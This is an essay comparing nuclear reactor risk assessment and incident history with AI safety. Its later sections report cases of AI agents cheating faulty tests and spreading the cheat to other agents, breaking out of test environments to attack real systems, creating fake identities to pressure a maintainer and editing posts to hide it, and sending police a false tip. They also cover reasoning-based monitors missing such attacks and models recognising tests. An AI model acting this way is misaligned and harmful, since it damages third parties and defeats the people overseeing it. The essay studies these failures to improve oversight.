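Manufacturers' figures could be lower still. General Electric estimated a chance of less than 1 in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down when a disturbance required it. Four independent safeguards that each failed once in 4,500 attempts would all fail together about that often. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the figure "nonsense", and experts in three countries put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One of them, E. P. Epler, pointed out that a single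 manufacturing defect had disabled every shutdown relay at a West German reactor, so extra relays gave no protection. In June 1980, 76 of 185 control rods at an American reactor failed to go in fully when an operator tried to shut it down. Operators inserted them after repeated attempts, and the reactor was not damaged.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak in the cooling circuit, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to estimate how often that sequence should occur, and notes how it ends, for instance with a cooled core or a melted one.

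The analyst estimates the probability of failure at each fork with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong to produce the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are all small. The analyst repeats this until the tree reaches parts with known failure rates. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme, and the Reactor Safety Study combined them with event trees.

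Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. Either pump can supply enough water, but both draw it through one valve, which sticks shut once in 5,000 demands. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands. Including valve failures, the system fails about 3 times in 10,000 demands. The valve causes two thirds of these failures, so engineers would gain more by adding a second valve in parallel than by buying better pumps.

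The valve is easy to find because it appears in the diagram. Other shared weaknesses do not. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards that analysts counted as independent. Leave the valve aside, and suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a defect in a part they both contain. If *p* is a pump's chance of failure and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

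*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. The shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of this. A third identical pump would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas with full independence it would bring it down to 1 in a million.

The table shows a small event tree that includes the pumps. Its assumptions are that a leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years, that the core melts if neither pump works, and that the containment fails in one melt out of ten.

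| Event | If the pumps are independent | If a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail when needed | 1 in 10,000 demands | About 1 in 900 demands |
| The core melts | 1 in 10 million reactor-years | About 1 in 900,000 reactor-years |
| The core melts and the containment fails | 1 in 100 million reactor-years | About 1 in 9 million reactor-years |

Multiplying a few ordinary failure rates as if the failures were independent is enough to reach the AEC's 1971 figure. Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic, because a power cut that stops the pumps could also stop the sprays that protect the containment.

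Something close to the two-pump example happened in 1985 at the Davis-Besse plant. After the main water supply to the steam generators failed, two steam-driven backup pumps started as designed, but both then ran too fast and shut off automatically. Steam had condensed in a long stretch of cold pipe, and slugs of water made the pumps' speed swing. The steam generators went without water for 12 minutes before operators restored the supply. The owner later added a pump driven by an electric motor, which steam problems could not disable.

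### The Browns Ferry fire

Ten years earlier, a candle flame had shown how much equipment a shared cause could disable. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were resealing an opening where electrical cables entered the reactor's containment building. They had used the wrong, more flammable kind of foam for the seal. When a technician checked for air leaks with a candle, as was common practice, air sucked the flame into the seal and the foam caught fire.

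The fire burned for about seven and a half hours, largely because staff feared that water would short-circuit safety equipment and used weaker extinguishers instead. When they finally used water, it put the fire out within minutes. By then the fire had destroyed more than 1,600 cables, of which 628 powered or controlled safety equipment. One reactor lost its whole emergency core cooling system and a second lost part of its own. Instruments in the control room showed equipment starting and stopping, and the fire had made some of these signals false. The operators improvised and prevented damage to the core.

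A fault tree could have shown every pump in that cooling system correctly, each with its own motor and circuit, and still have omitted the possibility that one fire could reach all the cables. Analysts can represent such a fire by adding an event that disables everything in its path, but they have to think of it first. They had some warning from a cable fire that disabled numerous safety systems at the San Onofre plant in California in 1968, and from a similar fire at the Indian Point plant in New York in 1971. AEC staff responded with guidance on separating cables in new plants. Risk assessment therefore reduces the need to learn from whole accidents, but analysts still rely on experience to learn which vulnerabilities the parts share.

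### What the 1975 study found

The AEC started the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 60 people spent three years and $4 million on it. They analysed two products of the scale-up, a 788 MWe pressurized water reactor and a 1,065 MWe boiling water reactor, each the largest of its type that was about to start operating.

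Before doing much of this work, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of 1 in a million per year for a core melt with serious health effects. The team's final estimate for any core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, surprised even Rasmussen, according to Wellock. For a fleet of 100 reactors, it meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The per-reactor estimate was 5,000 times the AEC's 1971 figure, but the AEC's figure was for a major accident, and the team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. For an accident that soon killed ten or more people, the team's estimate was 1 in 3 million, still about 30 times the AEC's figure.

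The team's ranking of accidents proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Large pipe breaks, on which regulators had focused, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. A small leak and operator error were central to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although the team had not predicted its exact sequence.

Where records of whole safety systems existed, the analysts checked their calculated failure rates against them and found a close match. But they called common-cause failures the most uncertain part of the study, and they found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage. They also applied results from two plants to a varied fleet of 100. They acknowledged that they could not prove they had included every important path to an accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change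 the overall risk.

### Why the NRC withdrew the summary

The executive summary expressed more confidence than the analysis supported. It put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a road accident. The road figure came from counting about 56,000 deaths in a year, while the reactor figure came from a long chain of estimates. According to Wellock, the idea for the comparison came from James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations.

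After strong criticism of the calculations, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The findings appeared in September 1978 in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, according to an NRC account of the review. They also criticised the study for evading some valid objections. Even so, they considered fault and event trees the best available tool where data were adequate, the *TMI-2 Reports Summary* notes. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary but continued to endorse the main report.

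Some analysts thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average figure was probably 12 times too high. The company was not a neutral judge, since it had worked on the original study, but it too concluded that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

The accident at Three Mile Island, however, is some evidence that the estimate was too low. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in the industry's first 400 reactor-years was only about 2 percent. (The President's Commission drew the opposite conclusion from the study's 1974 draft, presumably because it counted small leaks as well as core melts.) One accident can't show whether the estimate was wrong or the industry was unlucky, but it supports the reviewers' complaint about the uncertainty.

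### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear method for AI. Assessors start with a checklist of what a system can do, what it knows, and what its surroundings allow it to do. The checklist is meant to keep them from considering only the dangers that people already talk about. They then trace paths from these features to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For example, a criminal might use a system's skill at finding software flaws to attack a hospital, which then loses its records.

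Because past failures are scarce, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The written assumptions are probably the most valuable part, since critics of the Reactor Safety Study found its reasoning very hard to follow. The final numbers are less trustworthy because the uncertainty in each step compounds. If a path has four steps, and assessors know only that each has a chance between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the whole path has a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. That range contains both the AEC's 1971 estimate and Rasmussen's 1975 estimate, and the calculation is valid only if the four steps are independent.

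Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the main obstacle is the difficulty of breaking a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. The safeguards around a model are more like a power plant, because a developer can draw a fault tree for the passwords, network barriers and human approvals and measure how often each one fails. The model itself can appear in that tree only as a single component, and its failure rate may change with every new version. The model may also get around a barrier in ways the barrier's designers never considered.

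Even within one version, the rate can depend on small details of the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and agents could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In another, the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 30 of 68 agents working alone (44 percent) cheated. An analyst who used the first rate to predict the second would have underestimated it by a factor of about six.

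### Managing risk without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that developers should often do without probabilities. The standard formula for total risk multiplies the frequency of each possible harm by its consequence and adds up the results, so analysts must first list the harms. With a new technology they can't complete the list, and an attacker will look for whatever they left out. Gutfraind and Bier recommend drawing on more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields that don't depend on such a list. For instance, developers can pass a model's output through several different kinds of filter, or have the system hand over to a person when something unusual happens.

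In an earlier trial, engineers reviewed the strategies for a system that sometimes made up information. They judged 15 percent highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31 percent. This suggests that the catalogue is a useful source of ideas, but the trial did not involve attackers or measure whether the strategies reduced harm.

Reactor engineers in the 1960s took much the same approach. It worked well against the accidents they had in mind, but probability estimates, even poor ones, later revealed that they had neglected small leaks. Gutfraind and Bier accept that developers should move towards numerical methods as data accumulate. Their approach is also vulnerable to common-cause failures, because layers of protection add little if one weakness defeats them all.

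### Agents that fail together

AI developers often use one model to check another. If the two are copies, or learned from much the same data, they may overlook the same mistakes. The pump calculation applies here too. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in 100 tasks. An independent checker that misses one error in 100 would let through one error in 10,000 tasks. If the checker always misses a tenth of the model's errors because it shares the model's weaknesses, and misses one in 100 of the rest, it would let through about one error in 900 tasks.

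Agents working together can also influence one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. If four agents work in turn and each independently cheats 7 percent of the time, all four will cheat in about one run in 42,000. If the first cheats 7 percent of the time and each of the others follows 94 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, all four will cheat in about one run in 17.

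The behaviour also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No label showed whether the code had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is closer to the fire at Browns Ferry than to a defect shared by two pumps, because the failure moved from one agent to the next. An extra agent can make the others more likely to fail if they copy its work, whereas a spare pump does not normally have this effect on the first.

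Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so agents that share a model do not always have the same blind spots.

Vaid's results may not apply widely. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments. On a second problem tested in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped considerably if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After such a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

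One of the six main models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Including a model like this might protect a team against shared failures, as the electric pump did at Davis-Besse. But developers would need to test the particular combination, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. They could place a bad example in the shared record and count how many agents follow it, which would let them measure the team's rate of common-cause failures instead of assuming one.

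## Whether failures are seen in time

Operators can learn from a failure only if it leaves a trace, somebody detects the trace, and somebody recognises what it means. To prevent the same failure elsewhere, they must also tell the operators of similar systems. Reactors and AI models both leave plenty of traces, and most of the trouble has come from failing to detect them, recognise what they mean, or tell others.

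### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's own cooling water could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. After about 3 seconds a relief valve opened to let out steam, and after about 8 seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. About 5 seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

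No instrument measured the valve's position directly. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which could add about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. Operators judged how much water the cooling circuit held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally contains water with a cushion of steam above it. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water surged up towards the opening, so the level rose even though the circuit was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up, because without the steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure. About four and a half minutes in, they shut off one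 emergency pump and cut the flow from another to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the pumps alone, the accident would probably have been minor.

Other readings pointed to the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hotter than 200 °F (93 °C), which the plant's procedures listed as a sign of an open valve, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to high readings. After 15 minutes, the tank that collected the valve's discharge burst its safety seal and spilled water onto the containment floor. The tank's gauges were behind the main control panels. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. At eight minutes, an operator found that two closed valves were blocking a backup water supply. Opening them fixed this separate fault but added to the confusion.

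The main coolant pumps then began to shake because steam was passing through them along with the water. The operators stopped two of the four pumps after 73 minutes and the other two after 100. The water stopped circulating, and the top of the core was soon dry. After 142 minutes, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a backup valve on the same pipe. By then more than 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres), over a third of the cooling water, had escaped.

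The stuck valve produced signs within seconds, and the operators saw several of them, but more than two hours passed before anyone recognised what they meant.

### A warning that stayed inside the company

Other people had understood the problem long before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, whose reactor the nuclear power commentator Devanney describes in *A Little Background* as nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the President's Commission found that they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Their reactor was running at 9 percent of full power, while Three Mile Island's was at 97 percent and so had more than ten times as much decay heat to remove.

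Babcock & Wilcox had made both reactors. More than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, one of its engineers wrote in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The engineer wanted the company to tell operators to keep the emergency pumps running until they were sure pressure had recovered. Colleagues who dealt with the utilities asked whether this might cause other problems, and nobody had answered them by the time the core melted.

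The regulator had evidence too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on safety reviewed owners' event reports from 1976 to 1978, but its review is dated September 1979, six months after the accident. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the plant's owner later claimed $4 billion, alleging that it had suffered the loss because the NRC never told it about Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim.

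The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, in several important cases, the companies had failed to gather enough safety information, analyse what they had, or act on it. It found a similar problem at the NRC. But the report of the Davis-Besse event was one of thousands, most of them trivial, and no one had a systematic way to pick out the few that mattered.

### Scoring near misses

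A precursor is an event that did little harm but contained part of a sequence that could lead to a serious accident. In 1979 the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program to find and score such events, as outside reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had recommended the year before. To score an event, an analyst enters the failures that happened into the plant's event tree and recalculates the chance that the core would have been seriously damaged. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

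The two-pump cooling system from the discussion of common-cause failures shows how this works. Each pump fails once in 100 demands, and both fail together about once in 900. If a leak occurs and one pump does not start, the chance that the other fails too is

0.00108/0.01 ≈ 11 percent.

If one pump fails but the other starts, the core stays cool and the operators may conclude that the system worked. An analyst would record the event as a one-in-nine chance of core damage, at least until someone found out why the first pump had failed.

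Some of the highest scores belong to events that the industry had treated as minor at the time.

| Event | Approximate chance of serious core damage |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: fire destroys cables | 1 in 5 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: relief valve sticks open | 1 in 14 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: a dropped light bulb short-circuits instruments | 1 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, 1985: both backup pumps shut off | 1 in 100 |
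| Davis-Besse, 2002: corrosion eats into the reactor vessel's lid | 1 in 170 |

Analysts can also use the scores to estimate how often cores should melt. If the precursors in a period have scores *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the industry ran for *T* reactor-years, the rate is roughly

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*T*.

With only the first three events in the table and 400 reactor-years, this gives 0.37/400, or about one damaged core in 1,100 reactor-years, a rate about 18 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The clean record before Three Mile Island was consistent with any rate up to 1 in 130 reactor-years, so the near misses added a good deal of information to the count of accidents.

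This calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody had scored these events before March 1979. The method may also exaggerate the rate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's first study for the program, which covered 1969 to 1979 and included Three Mile Island, put the rate between about 1 in 220 and 1 in 590. Industry reviewers thought this was far too high, partly because the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising.

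Significant precursors occurred repeatedly in the 1970s but later became rare, and the NRC's annual reviews into the early 2020s list none after 2002. This agrees with the steep fall Benson found in ordinary event reports. The 2002 event is still a reason for caution, because analysts can score a precursor only after somebody has recognised it as one. At the Davis-Besse reactor, acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. For years, rust had clogged filters inside the containment building, and workers had replaced them repeatedly without finding out where the rust came from.

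### Logs that nobody had read

People discovered most of the AI incidents of 2026 through written records. An AI agent usually leaves a transcript of every command it gave, every result it received and, often, the reasoning it wrote. But weeks or months could pass before anyone read the relevant part.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

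The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour before the site's own security removed it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

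Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January. It was among additional runs with internet access that staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

| Incident | Began | Detected | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | Gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer |
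| Three other Claude models enter real systems | April at the earliest | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's review of its test logs |
| Agents target real people in a UK government test | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |

The false tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model from creating accounts, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the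 scene, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic's logs and the police website's database both contained records of the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it nine days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter had kept it from reaching any detective. The police called the delay unacceptable.

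Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. In most cases the model could not complete its task as given and worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

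### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed its own incident much sooner. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out what the models could do at their most capable, it had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

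In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly objected to the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

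AISI's security staff noticed this on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test itself. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site. An agent that avoided Tor might have continued for much longer.

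Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw this as the common failure in that summer's incidents at several organisations. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI explains that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This closely resembles the reactor containment problem of the 1960s.

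If an analyst scored the British test as a precursor, the score would depend on how often a maintainer in that position would approve the code. AISI considers the margin narrow in several of the cases, because alert people stopped the agents and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

Communication worked better than after Davis-Besse. OpenAI's disclosure led another company to search its logs within two days, and AISI published its account a week after the alert. The public record can still be slow to update. The AI Incident Database (2026) did not add an entry for an incident Anthropic disclosed on 7 April until 30 July.

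### What a model's reasoning can hide

In July, Anthropic read its transcripts and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational mistakes than to a failure of alignment. The models kept writing that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely believed them. By September it had changed its mind. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

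Anthropic reached the new view through experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the transcript, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to treat them as evidence of a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

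*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments done for AISI. The researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run even with all 16. After the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

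A model's written reasoning therefore has the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island. The light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had closed. An investigator can similarly mistake a stated belief for the cause of an action, and so can an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it judged that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

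The comparison is imperfect because the light never indicated the valve's position, while a model's reasoning is often a good guide to what it will do. AISI's researchers relied on the model's reasoning for much of their analysis and doubted they could have understood the incident without it.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers rely mainly on testing to find an AI model's faults before release. Unlike a reactor, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the test may miss faults.

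Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and three later Claude models in 1 percent or fewer. The later Claude models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its runs. The researchers could not say with confidence how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

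A simple calculation shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *q* when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. Testers will observe a rate of

(1 − *r*)*q*.

For Mythos 5, with *r* at 2 percent and an observed rate of 60 percent, *q* would be about 61 percent. A model with the same *q* that recognised 95 percent of tests would misbehave in only 3 percent of them. To reach the 0.3 percent that Järviniemi and colleagues observed in Mythos 5.1, it would have to recognise 99.5 percent. Such near-perfect recognition seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

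Results from another setup suggest that how often a model behaves harmfully depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had rarely attacked in AISI's scenarios, engaged in such behaviour about 30 percent of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

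A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more freely than it would attack a real one. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence against a model, because the model in the July incident wrongly called its target simulated.

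Developers also have to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Complete logs and exact replays

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The report draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

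However, AI investigators have records that nuclear investigators lacked. After Three Mile Island, people reconstructed the accident from charts, printouts and interviews. They did not know how badly the fuel had melted until they lowered a camera into the core in 1982. AISI and Anthropic had a written record of each step and could replay it. With the same ability, the NRC could have rerun the Davis-Besse stuck-valve event at full power to find out what the operators' mistake would do.

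But a developer has to keep the logs and read them. A first scan of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 400 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. A model used this way can share the blind spots of the model it is checking, as with the copied checker discussed earlier. Developers also have no logs to search when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

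Some failures are now detected sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar system would have helped at Three Mile Island only if the designers had known which reading it should act on. AI developers likewise don't know which signals would reveal failures they have not yet imagined.

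Replays are limited too, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. They are trying to make the simulations more realistic.

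## Whether a step can be undone

Software is easier to reverse than a reactor in some ways and harder in others, although people often assume it is simply easier. A developer can switch off an AI model in an afternoon, whereas a utility that regrets buying a reactor may own it for decades. But reversing a step can mean any of four things: stopping a system while it is running, withdrawing a design so that nobody goes on using it, undoing harm that a system has done, or switching to a different technology after money, skills and habits have built up around the old one.

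### Stopping a system

Control rods end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still produces decay heat and must still be cooled. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant's generators and electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, all three cores melted over the next few days. Stopping a reactor is therefore safe only if its pumps, or a substitute, keep working.

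A hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls and which customers use over the internet, has nothing like decay heat. It stops computing when staff end the program, but its earlier actions may still have effects. An AI agent can schedule a program to run next week or leave a message that another agent acts on. In the British government's test in July 2026, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one.

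Database engineers handle that last problem by grouping related changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels in full, so an interruption leaves the records consistent. Developers could plan some of an agent's work the same way, but many tasks, such as negotiating by email, have no cancel step. If people give models continuous control of physical equipment, stopping a model will become more like stopping a reactor, because something else will have to take over at once.

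### Withdrawing a design

American regulators took several groups of reactors out of service in 1979. On 13 March, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered five plants in four states to shut down. An engineering firm had used a computer program that combined earthquake loads on the pipes incorrectly, so some pipes might have been too weak. After the accident, utilities with other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them down to make changes, and the NRC confirmed the shutdowns by order. Most of the Babcock & Wilcox plants were running again within months, but the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985.

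The NRC knew where every affected reactor was, and no owner could hide one. The difficulty was the expense of shutting them down. A 900 MWe plant can produce 21.6 million kilowatt-hours a day, and while it is idle the utility has to generate or buy that electricity elsewhere.

Withdrawing a hosted model is usually much cheaper than retiring a reactor. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. It finished overnight for free users and expected to finish for paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

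A US government order caused the next prominent withdrawal. Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received an order barring foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either version, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had decided that letting a foreign person use the models was an export that needed a licence, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, nobody had previously enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

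The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes their return as the start of a fragile truce. If the order was a mistake, as Anthropic believes, it was fairly easy to correct.

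| Withdrawal | Time in service beforehand | Time to take effect | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American reactors, March 1979 | About two to six years | Days | Other power stations |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Three days | One to two days | The previous version |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three days | Hours | Older Anthropic models |

Both AI withdrawals came only three days after release, while the older models were still available, so few customers can have reorganised their work around the new ones. The two withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about how easily a company could withdraw a model that people had relied on for a year. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Removing GPT-4o was technically no harder than the April withdrawal, but by then people were used to the model. Many users protested, and within days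 the company brought it back for paying customers.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also defeat the built-in safeguards by training the model further or finding prompts that get around them. If the developer later publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it. In this respect an open-weight model is less reversible than a reactor, because the NRC had a list of the plants it wanted to shut in 1979, while there is no complete record of who has downloaded a model.

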